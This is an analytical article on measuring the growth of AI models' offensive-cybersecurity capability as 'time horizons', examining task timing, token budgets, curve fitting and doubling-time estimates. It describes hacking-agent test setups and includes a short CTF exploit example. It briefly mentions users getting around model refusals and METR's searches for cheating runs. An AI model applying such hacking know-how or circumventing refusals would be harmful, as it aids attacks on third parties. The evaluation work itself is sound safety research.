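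The opposite happened when Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The benchmark's human times are estimates for an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. These estimates were too short compared with the times METR's contractors took, especially for the easiest problems. The time horizon on this benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. Kwa and colleagues think the estimated times probably explain some of the difference. If the estimates explained all of it, g would be about 2.

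Random errors matter less, but they do not cancel out completely. The tasks with the longest recorded times will include too many overestimates, and those with the shortest too many underestimates, which makes the scale slightly too wide at both ends, as if g were a little above 1. For instance, if the tasks' true times and the errors both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with standard deviations of 3.5 doublings and one doubling respectively, a true doubling time of 5.7 months would appear as about 5.3 months.

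Errors can also affect only part of the range of task lengths. If Lyptus's times for the longest tasks were twice the correct values and its other times were right, the newest models' horizons would be about double their correct length, while the 2024 models' horizons would be correct. Two years at 5.7 months per doubling contain about 4.2 doublings. Removing one leaves 3.2, which raises the doubling time to about seven and a half months. The high published scores on CyberGym and CVE-Bench, which supply many of the longest tasks, are one reason to take this possibility seriously, although differences in test conditions may also explain them.

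### From six minutes to 3.2 hours

If the pilot's time horizon of six minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's of 3.2 hours belonged to the same series, the horizon would have doubled five times in about eight months, or once every seven weeks. That is more than three times as fast as either study's trend.

The change in human times alone could account for a good part of this. The upper ends of the InterCode-CTF ranges suggest that puzzles the pilot put at around ten minutes now count as 40-minute puzzles. If so, two of the five doublings would come from assigning longer times to the same tasks. The 2026 study also added tasks involving flaws in real software and dropped many of the pilot's tasks. On the CTF puzzles, the pilot stopped a model after 15 or 25 commands, while Lyptus let it use two million tokens. Such limits can have a large effect, as shown by the rise in GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon when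 it had a bigger budget.

The pilot also found growth about twice as fast as the 2026 study did over the same period. The pilot's trend began in 2019 and had a doubling time of five months, while the 2026 study found a doubling time of 9.8 months from that year. Counting back from six minutes at one doubling every five months gives GPT-2 a time horizon of well under a second, less than the shortest task in the pilot's table. The later study gave it 30 seconds. If human times were the only thing that had changed, the pilot's would have a g of about 2 relative to the new ones, but other changes surely contributed. Although the pilot's five months is close to the later figure of 5.7, the mismatch is too large for the pilot to count as independent confirmation.

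A fairer comparison uses only the 2026 study, which retested o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro under the new conditions. GPT-5.3 Codex, with a horizon of 3.1 hours, came out about ten months after o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, the horizon grows a little more than threefold in ten months, not thirtyfold. Projecting back from 3.1 hours at that rate gives a little under an hour for April 2025. The trend line must be lower still at that date, because GPT-5.3 Codex is above it.

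## How the AI models were run, and what a larger token budget changed

Lyptus tested 15 models, which Clark lists by year of release.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | | |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | | |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | |
| 2025 | o3, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, GPT-5.2 Codex | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek V3.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro |
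| 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 |

Chinese developers released DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-5 as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lyptus used GLM-5 to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

None of the models dates from 2023, probably because developers withdraw old models. For the 2025 pilot, Peters wanted GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and the early Claude and Gemini models, but the public could apparently no longer use them. GPT-2 was available only because anyone can download it, so Peters ran it locally. Peters warned that such withdrawals would eventually prevent public researchers from using the method, and hoped developers would give safety researchers access to archived models.

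The early models may also be newer than their dates suggest. The pilot used davinci-002 for GPT-3, with a date of July 2020, and gpt-3.5-turbo for GPT-3.5, with a date of March 2022. OpenAI released both versions in 2023. If Lyptus used them again, and they write better commands than the originals, the early time horizons are too long for their dates and growth since 2019 looks slower than it was. This would not affect the trend since 2024.

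The 5.7-month trend also has a gap, with no models released between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. The pilot had tested two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from those months, but neither is on Clark's list. Only two models in the trend came out before the gap, about ten weeks apart.

### One attempt at a task

The fullest account of how a run works comes from the pilot. Payne built new test software for the 2026 study, so details may have changed, but most tests of this kind use the same basic procedure.

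Each attempt runs in a container, a sealed environment where the model can run commands without affecting anything outside it. The container holds the task's files, and some tasks add a server for the model to attack over a network. For the Cybench puzzles, the container runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools.

A model can only produce text, so it needs software called a scaffold to run its commands and return the results. The pilot used a simple scaffold called ReAct, which has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. In the loop that Cybench describes, the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and adds the output to a record that the model can use for its next step.

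In one InterCode-CTF puzzle, for example, a server encrypts the flag by combining it with a secret stream of bits using XOR, an operation that cancels out when applied twice. The flaw is that the server reuses the same stream to encrypt any text a visitor sends. The model sends some text and XORs the encrypted reply with that text to recover the stream. It then XORs the stream with the encrypted flag to recover the flag.

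The model submits the flag, and a program compares it with the right answer. The rules vary between studies. In its Cybench tests, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what hacking agents cost to run, allows three submissions per attempt and accepts any answer that contains the flag, ignoring capitalization. An attempt fails if the model runs out of submissions or budget before giving an accepted answer.

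The two-million-token budget allows fewer steps than it might seem to, because a model usually rereads the whole record before each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and all the rereading counts towards the budget, the model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, and reaches two million after about 62 steps. A budget five times as large, ten million tokens, would last for about 140 steps, only a little over twice as many. Scaffolds that shorten the record as it grows can fit more steps into the same budget.

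GPT-2 and GPT-3 only continue text, so they cannot work in this loop. For the terminal commands, Peters put each request into a template with examples of tool use, so that a command was the natural continuation. Peters entered zeros for both models on the competition puzzles, which seems fair because a model that struggles with a single command has almost no chance of breaking an encryption scheme.

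### Repeated attempts and refusals

The pilot made one attempt per task. Peters planned three to five for the larger study, but neither Clark nor The Decoder reports how many Lyptus made. The actual number may not match the plan, which also included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, neither of which is among the 15 models.

Lyptus clearly could not afford many repeats with large token budgets. It spent about $10,000 on model access. One attempt by every model at every task makes 4,365 attempts, which works out to $2.29 each, and four attempts per task would leave 57 cents for each. The actual cost per attempt varied widely, since the older models cost far less to run than the newest ones.

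Repeating a task helps only when the model sometimes passes it and sometimes fails. If the model always passes or always fails, six attempts give the same result as one. GPT-5 was that consistent on about two-thirds of METR's software tasks near its time horizon. Adding more tasks would often reduce the uncertainty more than repeating the same ones.

Neither Clark nor The Decoder explains how Lyptus counted refusals. Developers train their models to decline some requests for help with hacking, and a tester who records a refusal as a failure will get a shorter time horizon. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable for measuring what an ordinary user could get from the model, but it understates what the model could do for someone who had found a way around the refusals. If newer models also refuse more often, the measured trend will understate how fast capability is growing. Peters's plan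 included work on prompts to give models a fair opportunity to succeed, which may have reduced the problem.

METR makes six attempts per task. Before the runs, it tries each new model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a suitable scaffold and fix faults unrelated to ability. Afterwards, it uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search the results for cheating, and several people review the suspicious runs. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens, which mattered a great deal in the Lyptus study.

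### Ten million tokens instead of two

The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with a larger token budget. Lyptus got the higher figure by rerunning only the tasks that the model had failed with the smaller budget, according to the unsigned web summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*.

The increase can be converted into months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time:

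10.5 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 3.4

log₂ 3.4 ≈ 1.8 doublings

1.8 × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

GPT-5.3 Codex came out in February 2026. Raising its token budget lengthened its time horizon by as much as the trend would predict for a new model released around December.

Some of that gain probably came from having a second attempt, whatever the budget. A model that failed a task through bad luck got another chance, while its lucky passes stayed in the results. The size of this effect depends on how steeply the success curve falls. Suppose that the 80% time horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, as in METR's first measurements, and that the original result came from one attempt per task. If the chance of success on one attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in two is

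1 − (1 − p)² = p + p(1 − p)

The chance of at least one success in two independent attempts reaches 50% when the chance of success on each attempt, p, is about 29%. On such a curve, that happens at a task length of 8.6 hours. A second attempt with the original two million tokens would then alone produce most of the reported increase.

That is an extreme case, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. If GPT-5.3 Codex is as consistent as GPT-5 was on METR's tasks, its results vary on only about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. The second attempt then adds about a third as much, p(1 − p) ÷ 3, and the horizon rises to about 4.5 hours. The larger budget would account for the rest of the increase, from 4.5 to 10.5 hours, which is 1.2 doublings, or about seven months of the trend. Ten months is therefore too high an estimate for the budget alone.

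A fairer test would give every attempt the larger budget from the start and count the successes both within the first two million tokens and within the full budget. Both counts would then come from the same attempts, and a retry would not raise either one.

Extrapolating beyond the longest tasks, which seem to take about 6.8 hours, also adds uncertainty. On a curve as steep as the one above, a model with a 10.5-hour time horizon would pass 59% of the 6.8-hour tasks. A pass rate of 55% would imply a horizon of 8.6 hours, and 65% would imply about 14 hours. A few lucky or unlucky results on the longest tasks could easily make that much difference. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that GPT-5.3 Codex, with ten million tokens and a second attempt, could pass more than half of the longest tasks in the study, but it gives little evidence of how much longer tasks would have to be for its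 success rate to fall to 50%.

Other tests support the finding that recent models benefit from larger budgets. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular tested models on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and tracked how many attempts had succeeded at each smaller budget, so retries did not inflate the gains. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so Lyptus probably underestimated what GPT-5.3 Codex could do, even with the larger budget. In AISI's simulated corporate attack, GPT-5.3 Codex was among the models that kept making progress up to 100 million tokens, though only five of its runs went that far.

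Not every model benefits from a larger token budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compared budgets of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens for two unnamed models on Cybench and InterCode-CTF. Raising the limit hardly improved one model's success rate, even though that model hit the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. A model can use up its budget because it is stuck, not only because it is making slow progress. AISI and Irregular say that this used to be the usual pattern, because models lost track of what they had done and recovered badly from mistakes. They date the change to November 2025, so it would affect only the last few models in the Lyptus study.

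### Fixed and generous budgets

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures their time horizons, although it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. It says a fixed limit makes results comparable over time, and that without one, recent models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. The limit is partly a way to keep an ageing set of tasks useful. Lyptus faced the same problem, since Peters expected its tasks to saturate at higher budgets.

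A fixed token limit still favours models that reach an answer in fewer tokens, even if another model could solve just as many tasks with a larger limit. A price limit would produce different comparisons, because developers charge different amounts per token.

A large token budget makes sense for these tests because attackers can choose their own. At 50 million tokens, UK AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Lyptus offered its experts up to $100 an hour, so 3.1 hours of expert time could cost $310. The tasks and models differ, but an attacker with a valuable target would have little reason to stop at two million tokens. UK AISI also points out that spending more tokens on its cyber ranges takes no special skill.

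Irregular proposes choosing a token budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. Cost per success is high when the budget is too small for many attempts to succeed, falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for judging whether an attack is affordable. But that budget differs between models and tasks, so using it would give up the fixed conditions that make a trend easier to interpret.

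Money probably limited Lyptus's choice too. Its funding request first asked for $5,000 for model access. After Becker urged Lyptus to ask for more, Peters drafted one plan with $50,000 for model access and another with $150,000, and said the larger plan would pay for proper tests at adequate token budgets.

The web summary describes the study's results as lower bounds on what the best models of early 2026 could do, which is right as far as the token budget is concerned. But leaked solutions, lenient grading or overestimated human times would all inflate the measured time horizons, so the true figures may not be higher.

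According to The Decoder, the researchers also take the 10.5-hour result to mean that they are underestimating the rate of progress. One model's result cannot show this by itself, because the doubling time would stay the same if a larger budget increased every model's time horizon 3.4-fold. The estimated rate is too low only if older models would gain less than newer ones. Neither Clark nor The Decoder mentions a rerun of an older model, so the best evidence on this point comes from AISI and Irregular, who found that older models gained from larger budgets, but less than newer ones.

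The possible error in the doubling time is fairly large. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, the time horizon doubles about 4.2 times in two years. If a larger budget added nothing for the models at the start of those two years and the full 1.8 doublings for the newest, the total would be 6.0 doublings and the doubling time would be four months. If the newest models gained only the 1.2 doublings left after allowing for the second attempt, the doubling time would be about 4.4 months. Older models gain something too, so the real correction is probably smaller than in either calculation.

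## Turning passes and failures into a time horizon

The runs produce a list of tasks for each model, with a human time and a pass or failure for each task. Passes and failures rarely divide cleanly by task length. A model may pass a five-hour task and fail a ten-minute one. The success curve reduces the list to a single number by estimating how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

### The success curve

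The formula uses the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds are zero at a 50% chance, positive above it and negative below it. The curve assumes that they fall by the same amount each time human time doubles:

log-odds of success = b × log₂(h ÷ t)

As before, t is the human time of the task and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The steepness b is now measured per doubling of human time, so it is about 0.69 times the β of the earlier formula.

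Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 3.2 hours, or 192 minutes. Suppose its steepness were 0.6, an illustrative value that does not come from Lyptus. A 24-minute task is one-eighth as long as the time horizon, or three halvings, so the log-odds of success would be 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The chance of success would be 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.8), or about 86%.

| Human time | log₂(h ÷ t) | Log-odds | Chance of success |
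|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 7 | 4.2 | 98.5% |
| 24 minutes | 3 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 96 minutes | 1 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 3.2 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 6.4 hours | −1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 12.8 hours | −2 | −1.2 | 23% |

At the 80% time horizon, the odds of success are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39:

0.6 × log₂(192 ÷ t) = 1.39

log₂(192 ÷ t) ≈ 2.31

t ≈ 192 ÷ 4.96 ≈ 39 minutes

A steepness of 0.6 is realistic for software tasks. Kwa and colleagues found 80% time horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to a steepness b between about 0.54 and 0.69.

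The formula comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. In Peters's summary, the log-odds of a right answer equal a × (θ − β), where θ is the student's ability, β is the question's difficulty (not the steepness above) and a is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. For time horizons, ability becomes log₂ h and difficulty becomes log₂ t.

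Using human time as the difficulty expresses a model's ability in hours, and 3.2 hours is easier to grasp than an ability score of 1.7. But the curve then treats all tasks with the same human time as equally hard, whether they involve breaking a cipher or crashing a video decoder. Each model also has its own steepness, whereas in the exam version each question does.

### Fitting the curve

Maximum likelihood, a standard method, finds the values of h and b that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. It is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. On the illustrative curve, where b is 0.6, a model fails a 90-second task about once in 70 attempts. If b were 1.2, it would fail about once in 4,400. A few failures on tasks this short therefore almost rule out the steeper curve, even if it fits the longer tasks better.

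Changing a model's failures to passes can lower its time horizon. Alexander Barry showed this in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note on the method's weak points that METR published in March 2026. He took Claude Opus 4.6's results on METR's software tasks and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a pass. The model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the best-fitting curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% time horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

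The Lyptus set may be prone to the same problem, because an AI model grades its shortest tasks. If the grader wrongly rejects a few good answers from a strong model, the fitted curve becomes shallower and the 50% time horizon will probably be too long, even though a wrongly recorded failure would normally make a model look worse.

Human time predicts hacking success moderately well. For the curves in the 2025 pilot, Peters reported McFadden pseudo-R² values between 0.25 and 0.40. On this measure, 0 means human time predicts results no better than the model's average success rate does, and 1 means the curve predicts every result with certainty. Peters considers these values good by the measure's usual standards, but they still leave a lot of variation unexplained, probably in part because the pilot's time estimates were rough.

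### 50% and 80% time horizons

Solving the formula for any model gives

log₂(80% time horizon) = log₂(50% time horizon) − 1.39 ÷ b

If all models have the same b, the last term is a constant. Each model's 80% time horizon is then the same fraction of its 50% time horizon, so a 5.7-month doubling time at 50% would also hold at 80%.

The 50% and 80% time horizons grow at different rates if the steepness, b, changes over time. If the 50% time horizon doubles every 5.7 months for two years (4.2 doublings) while b rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the gap between the two time horizons shrinks from 2.8 doublings to 2.0. The 80% time horizon then gains about 5.0 doublings, or one every 4.8 months. If b instead falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the 80% time horizon doubles every 7.0 months.

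On software tasks, steepness seems to have stayed fairly constant, since Kwa and colleagues measured nearly the same doubling time at 50% success (207 days) as at 80% (204 days). Barry found that one steepness shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate steepness for each model. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison, and the shared steepness did better on 11 of their 12 measures. This suggests that estimating each model's steepness separately adds more noise than information, although the models may still differ in steepness. A shared steepness would be sensible for Lyptus too, given how few long tasks it had.

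The level of the 80% time horizon is much harder to determine than its growth rate, partly because "80% success" can mean two things. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separates an 80% chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for its length from an 80% chance on a task picked at random from all those of that length.

A made-up case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 192 minutes and a steepness of 1.2 on tasks of typical difficulty, which gives it an 80% time horizon of 86 minutes on those tasks. Then suppose half of all tasks are as hard for the model as typical tasks four times their length, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks a quarter of their length. At 192 minutes, its chance of success is 8% on the harder half and 92% on the easier half, which still average 50%. At 86 minutes, the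 chances are 27% and 98%, which average only 62%. The average reaches 80% only when the tasks are as short as 37 minutes.

Moss estimated that the two meanings gave 80% time horizons that differed by roughly a factor of ten on METR's data. For the most recent model in the analysis, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, they were about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes. Moss first argued that METR was measuring the typical case and so overstating what models could do reliably. METR staff replied that METR fits one curve to all the tasks, so the spread in difficulty already makes the slope shallower. The made-up case supports their reply, because a single curve with a steepness of 0.6 has an 80% time horizon of 39 minutes, close to the 37 minutes for a random task. Moss withdrew the claim about the typical case but doubted that METR's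 figure matched the random one either.

A statistician who works with METR also used the random-task meaning and found 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The two analyses treated tasks without measured human times differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Competent analysts can differ by more than a factor of ten about the same model's 80% time horizon. Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months was still close to METR's, because changing every model's time horizon by a similar factor doesn't change the trend.

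The threshold that matters for hacking depends on the consequences of failure. An attacker who can retry unnoticed may accept a 50% chance of success, or much less. If one mistake would alert the target, 50% is poor and even 80% may not be enough. The formula can give a time horizon for any threshold, and on the illustrative curve the 95% time horizon is about six minutes. But Kwa and colleagues say they had too little data to measure such high reliability with confidence, and an occasional failure on a very easy task would change the result a lot.

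### How uncertain a time horizon is

If Lyptus had chosen a different 291 tasks, each model's time horizon would have been somewhat different. Analysts estimate the size of this effect with a bootstrap, which simulates new sets of tasks by drawing at random from the existing one. They put each task back after drawing it, so a new set of 291 will contain some tasks two or three times and omit others. They refit the curve to each new set, often thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons as the confidence interval.

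METR first draws families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, because similar tasks tend to produce similar results. Treating every attempt as independent evidence would make the interval far too narrow. If the attempts in METR's data were independent, a model would get the same result on every attempt at about 60% of tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian found that the actual share was 83%.

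The intervals widen when few tasks are longer than the time horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) fitted METR's curve to 50 problems from a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 3.38 hours, close to its Lyptus result, with a 90% interval from 1.77 to 9.25 hours. Only three or four of the problems had human times longer than the best models' time horizons.

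With four such problems, a bootstrap set contains four on average, but often only two or as many as six, and about one set in 65 contains none. These few results largely determine where the curve falls to 50%, because that point lies beyond most of the data. If the model passes most of them, the estimate can be very high, while its many results on shorter tasks keep the estimate from going very low. The upper end of the interval is therefore usually further from the estimate than the lower end. AISI has the same problem with its hacking tasks, the longest of which takes 12 hours, because the newest models it tests pass nearly all the longest ones.

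The 80% time horizon has a narrower interval because more tasks have human times near it. The strongest models on Project Euler had 80% horizons of 1 to 1.35 hours, and Holmes and Schmitt note that many more problems support these figures than the 50% ones. But a bootstrap doesn't determine what 80% should mean, and its interval doesn't include any error in the human times.

Clark quotes the Lyptus time horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours without error ranges. METR's estimates are usually uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, which would put Claude Opus 4.6 between 1.6 and 6.4 hours. That range is probably a reasonable guide. Lyptus had more tasks than METR, but its longest tasks seem to take only about twice as long as its best model's time horizon, so the upper limit could easily be higher than 6.4 hours.

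The growth rate is more certain than any single time horizon. All the models attempt the same tasks, so if the three-hour tasks are unusually easy, they raise the time horizon of every model whose estimate depends on them. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in their trend than in any single horizon. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. For the same reason, two models can differ clearly in ability even if their intervals overlap.

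### METR's corrected error and other modelling choices

The March note also explained a mistake that METR had just corrected. METR's fitting program had penalized steep curves. Statisticians often add such penalties, known as regularization, to prevent extreme estimates when data are scarce, but this one made every curve too shallow. A strong model usually succeeds on most of the tasks, so a shallower curve through its results reaches 50% at a longer task length, which made its time horizon too long. The penalty made the horizons of weak models too short, because most of their results are on tasks they usually fail.

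Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. A mistake like this exaggerates growth as well as the latest level. If the Lyptus time horizons were 20% too long for the newest models and correct for models from two years earlier, a doubling time of 5.7 months should be about 6.1. METR made the correction on 3 March, about a month before the Lyptus results appeared, so a copy of METR's older code would have contained the error.

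METR also estimated the effect of other choices and sources of error, mainly for its own recent models:

| Choice or source of error | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction | Not given separately |
| Another reasonable curve | Up to 35% shorter | Up to twice as long |
| Private tasks only | Similar for most models, but 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6 | Shorter for most recent models |
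| Noise in human times | Perhaps 30% shorter, with a plausible range of 0 to 60% | Perhaps 20% longer, with a plausible range of 0 to 50% |

Barry considers task selection the most important of these. Leaving out the public tasks, for example, cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few long AI research tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had failed four of these in at least half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed them almost every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks Opus 4.6 is simply good at this kind of optimization problem. Lyptus could not easily run the same check because its tasks come from public benchmarks.

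The formula's straight line in log-odds is also a choice, made for convenience and not required by anything in the way AI models work. Holmes and Schmitt also tried a simpler curve, which assumes that a model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute of human work. The chance of success then halves with every additional h minutes. With a time horizon of 192 minutes, this curve gives a 92% chance of success on a 24-minute task, compared with 86% on the illustrative success curve. Its 80% time horizon is 62 minutes rather than 39, and its chance of success at 6.4 hours is 25% rather than 35%.

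Both curve shapes fitted the Project Euler results tolerably well and gave similar 50% time horizons: 4.07 and 4.28 hours for the best model, GPT-5.4. This agreement is reassuring, but it is partly luck because so few tasks are that long. Another seemingly minor choice mattered much more on METR's data for Claude Opus 4.6. Using a shared steepness, which predicts unseen results better, reduced the 50% time horizon from 12 hours to a little over 8.

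Most of the reasonable alternatives shortened recent 50% time horizons but kept them within METR's wide intervals. They mattered most for Claude Opus 4.6, because its time horizon was near the top of METR's range of task lengths. The longest METR task takes 30 hours, two and a half times the model's 12-hour time horizon. On the Lyptus tasks, the ratio seems to be only about two, so the Lyptus figure is probably at least as sensitive. A 35% reduction for the newest models alone would raise the doubling time from 5.7 months to about 6.7. This is a serious correction, but the time horizon would still more than triple each year.

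### Equal ratios and equal gains

All these alternatives still assume that human time is a fair scale of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in a reanalysis published in October 2026. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, which they kept from sloping downwards so that a longer task could be as hard as a shorter one but not easier. All the models shared the same spline. In a second version, tasks with the same human time could also differ in difficulty. The reanalysis found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

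In the flat region, a small improvement in ability produces a large increase in time horizon. A model with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, on both short and long tasks, although the usual plot shows them almost two doublings apart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked that the new curves were not just fitting noise by leaving out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the results on them. Their curves beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. The gain came mostly from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these models' new time horizons were outside METR's original 95% intervals, while those of the strongest models hardly changed.

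*BRIDGE* (2026), a paper that estimates task difficulty from AI results on several benchmarks, seems to contradict this. It found that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and that the 50% time horizon doubles about every six months. But a straight line can fit the whole range well and still miss a flat stretch in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian found the same thing in their own results. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities on a suitable scale, without converting them to human time, the points almost matched METR's original time horizons. METR's plot may therefore be a better measure of general ability on these tasks than of task length in minutes.

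Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's data. The success curves are fitted without release dates, so the growth does not come from an assumption about dates.

The Lyptus trend since 2024 may begin in a similar flat region. Counting back from GPT-5.3 Codex's 3.1 hours at one doubling every 5.7 months gives a time horizon of about 14 minutes in May 2024, when GPT-4o was released. If hacking tasks had the same flat region, some of the rapid growth after that date would come from crossing task lengths where small gains in ability produce large gains in time horizon. Growth could then slow above 30 minutes even if models kept improving at the same rate.

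Whether the hacking tasks have such a region needs to be tested. The tasks between 18 and 35 minutes all seem to be beginners' competition puzzles, so difficulty could level off there and then jump where the university puzzles begin. Lyptus could test this by fitting one flexible curve to all 15 models and comparing its predictions with the straight line's on tasks left out of the fit. This would need no new runs, only the human times and each model's pass or failure on each task, which Lyptus already has.

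## Turning time horizons into a doubling time

The last step is to measure how quickly the time horizons of the best models have grown. The method plots log₂ of each time horizon against the model's release date and finds the straight line closest to the points:

log₂ h = a + s × d

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date in months and a sets the height of the line. The slope s is the number of doublings per month, so

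doubling time = 1 ÷ s

A slope of 0.102 gives a doubling time of 9.8 months, and a slope of 0.175 gives 5.7 months.

The closest line has the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. On a logarithmic scale, a model with twice the predicted time horizon is one unit above the line, whether the prediction is 30 seconds or three hours. GPT-2 therefore matters as much to the fit as any modern model. If the plot used minutes instead, an error of 30 seconds would be negligible next to an error of three hours.

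The line includes only frontier models, and deciding which models qualify takes some judgement. In the 2025 pilot, Peters labelled seven of nine models as state of the art and left o4-mini out of the trend, even though it had the longest time horizon.

Clark lists 15 models for the 2026 study, three of them from before 2024. Excluding the two open-weight models leaves 13 for the trend line starting in 2019 and 10 for the one starting in 2024. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also excluded because it is smaller than Claude Opus 4.6, 12 and 9 remain. These are small samples for a doubling time quoted to a tenth of a month.

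### Checking the long trend from its ends

The rough check of the long trend, from GPT-2's 30 seconds to Claude Opus 4.6's 3.2 hours (8.6 doublings), depends on GPT-2's release date. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version until November, which is the date Peters used in the pilot. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The doubling time between the two models is therefore

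84 months ÷ 8.6 ≈ 9.8 months, from February 2019

75 months ÷ 8.6 ≈ 8.7 months, from November 2019

The first result matches the 9.8 months of the study's own fit.

The match may be a sign that growth started slowly and sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 is above the fitted line. If that line has the same slope as a line drawn straight from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-2 must be above the fitted line by the same distance, and the models in between must be below it on average. Accelerating growth produces this pattern. With the November date, however, GPT-2 could be on either side of the line, so the inference depends on which date is right.

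### How large the acceleration is

Comparing 9.8 months with 5.7 understates the change, because the 9.8-month trend also includes every model since 2024. Extending the 5.7-month trend backward gives a rough doubling time for the earlier period. If that trend passed through Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 3.2 hours, it would give a time horizon of about 12 minutes in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Going from 30 seconds in February 2019 to 12 minutes takes 4.6 doublings in 61 months, or one every 13 months. The actual trend line is below Claude Opus 4.6, which would make the early growth even slower. So if the measurements are right, the growth rate more than doubled.

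Neither Clark nor The Decoder gives a reason for starting the second line in 2024. One precedent is METR (2026), which had already reported separate doubling times for software since 2019, 2023 and 2024. The choice is also less suspicious because Lyptus tested no models released between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, so any starting date in those two years would have given the same line. Because of that gap, the data can't show when growth sped up. The change could have come at any time during it, or during the later gap between GPT-4o and o3.

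The faster line depends heavily on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, the two models from 2024, because they were released long before the others. A least-squares line through the models released since 2024, leaving out the open-weight ones and Claude Sonnet 4.6, has nine points and a doubling time of 5.7 months. The doubling time would rise to about 7.7 months if the time horizons of the two 2024 models were really twice as long as measured. It would rise to only about 6.8 months if those of the two newest models were half as long as measured. An error of a factor of two is normal for a single time horizon.

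AISI ran a similar test on its own hacking data, leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model. But Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o probably share whatever errors exist in the times of the shorter tasks, so leaving out only one of them would not reveal the effect of those errors.

The long line has a different weakness. GPT-2's time horizon is based entirely on terminal commands, and those of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are probably based mostly on them. If the human times for these commands are too long relative to those for competition puzzles, the early time horizons are also too long, and growth since 2019 looks slower than it was. The line since 2024 would hardly change, so the error alone would make growth appear to accelerate.

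A least-squares line through 12 models (the nine above and the three early ones) gives a doubling time of 9.8 months. If the early time horizons were overestimated by a factor of four, correcting them would shorten the doubling time to about 7.6 months. Correcting a tenfold overestimate would shorten it to 6.6. The overestimate would have to be about 30-fold for the correction to bring the doubling time down to 5.7 months and remove the acceleration completely.

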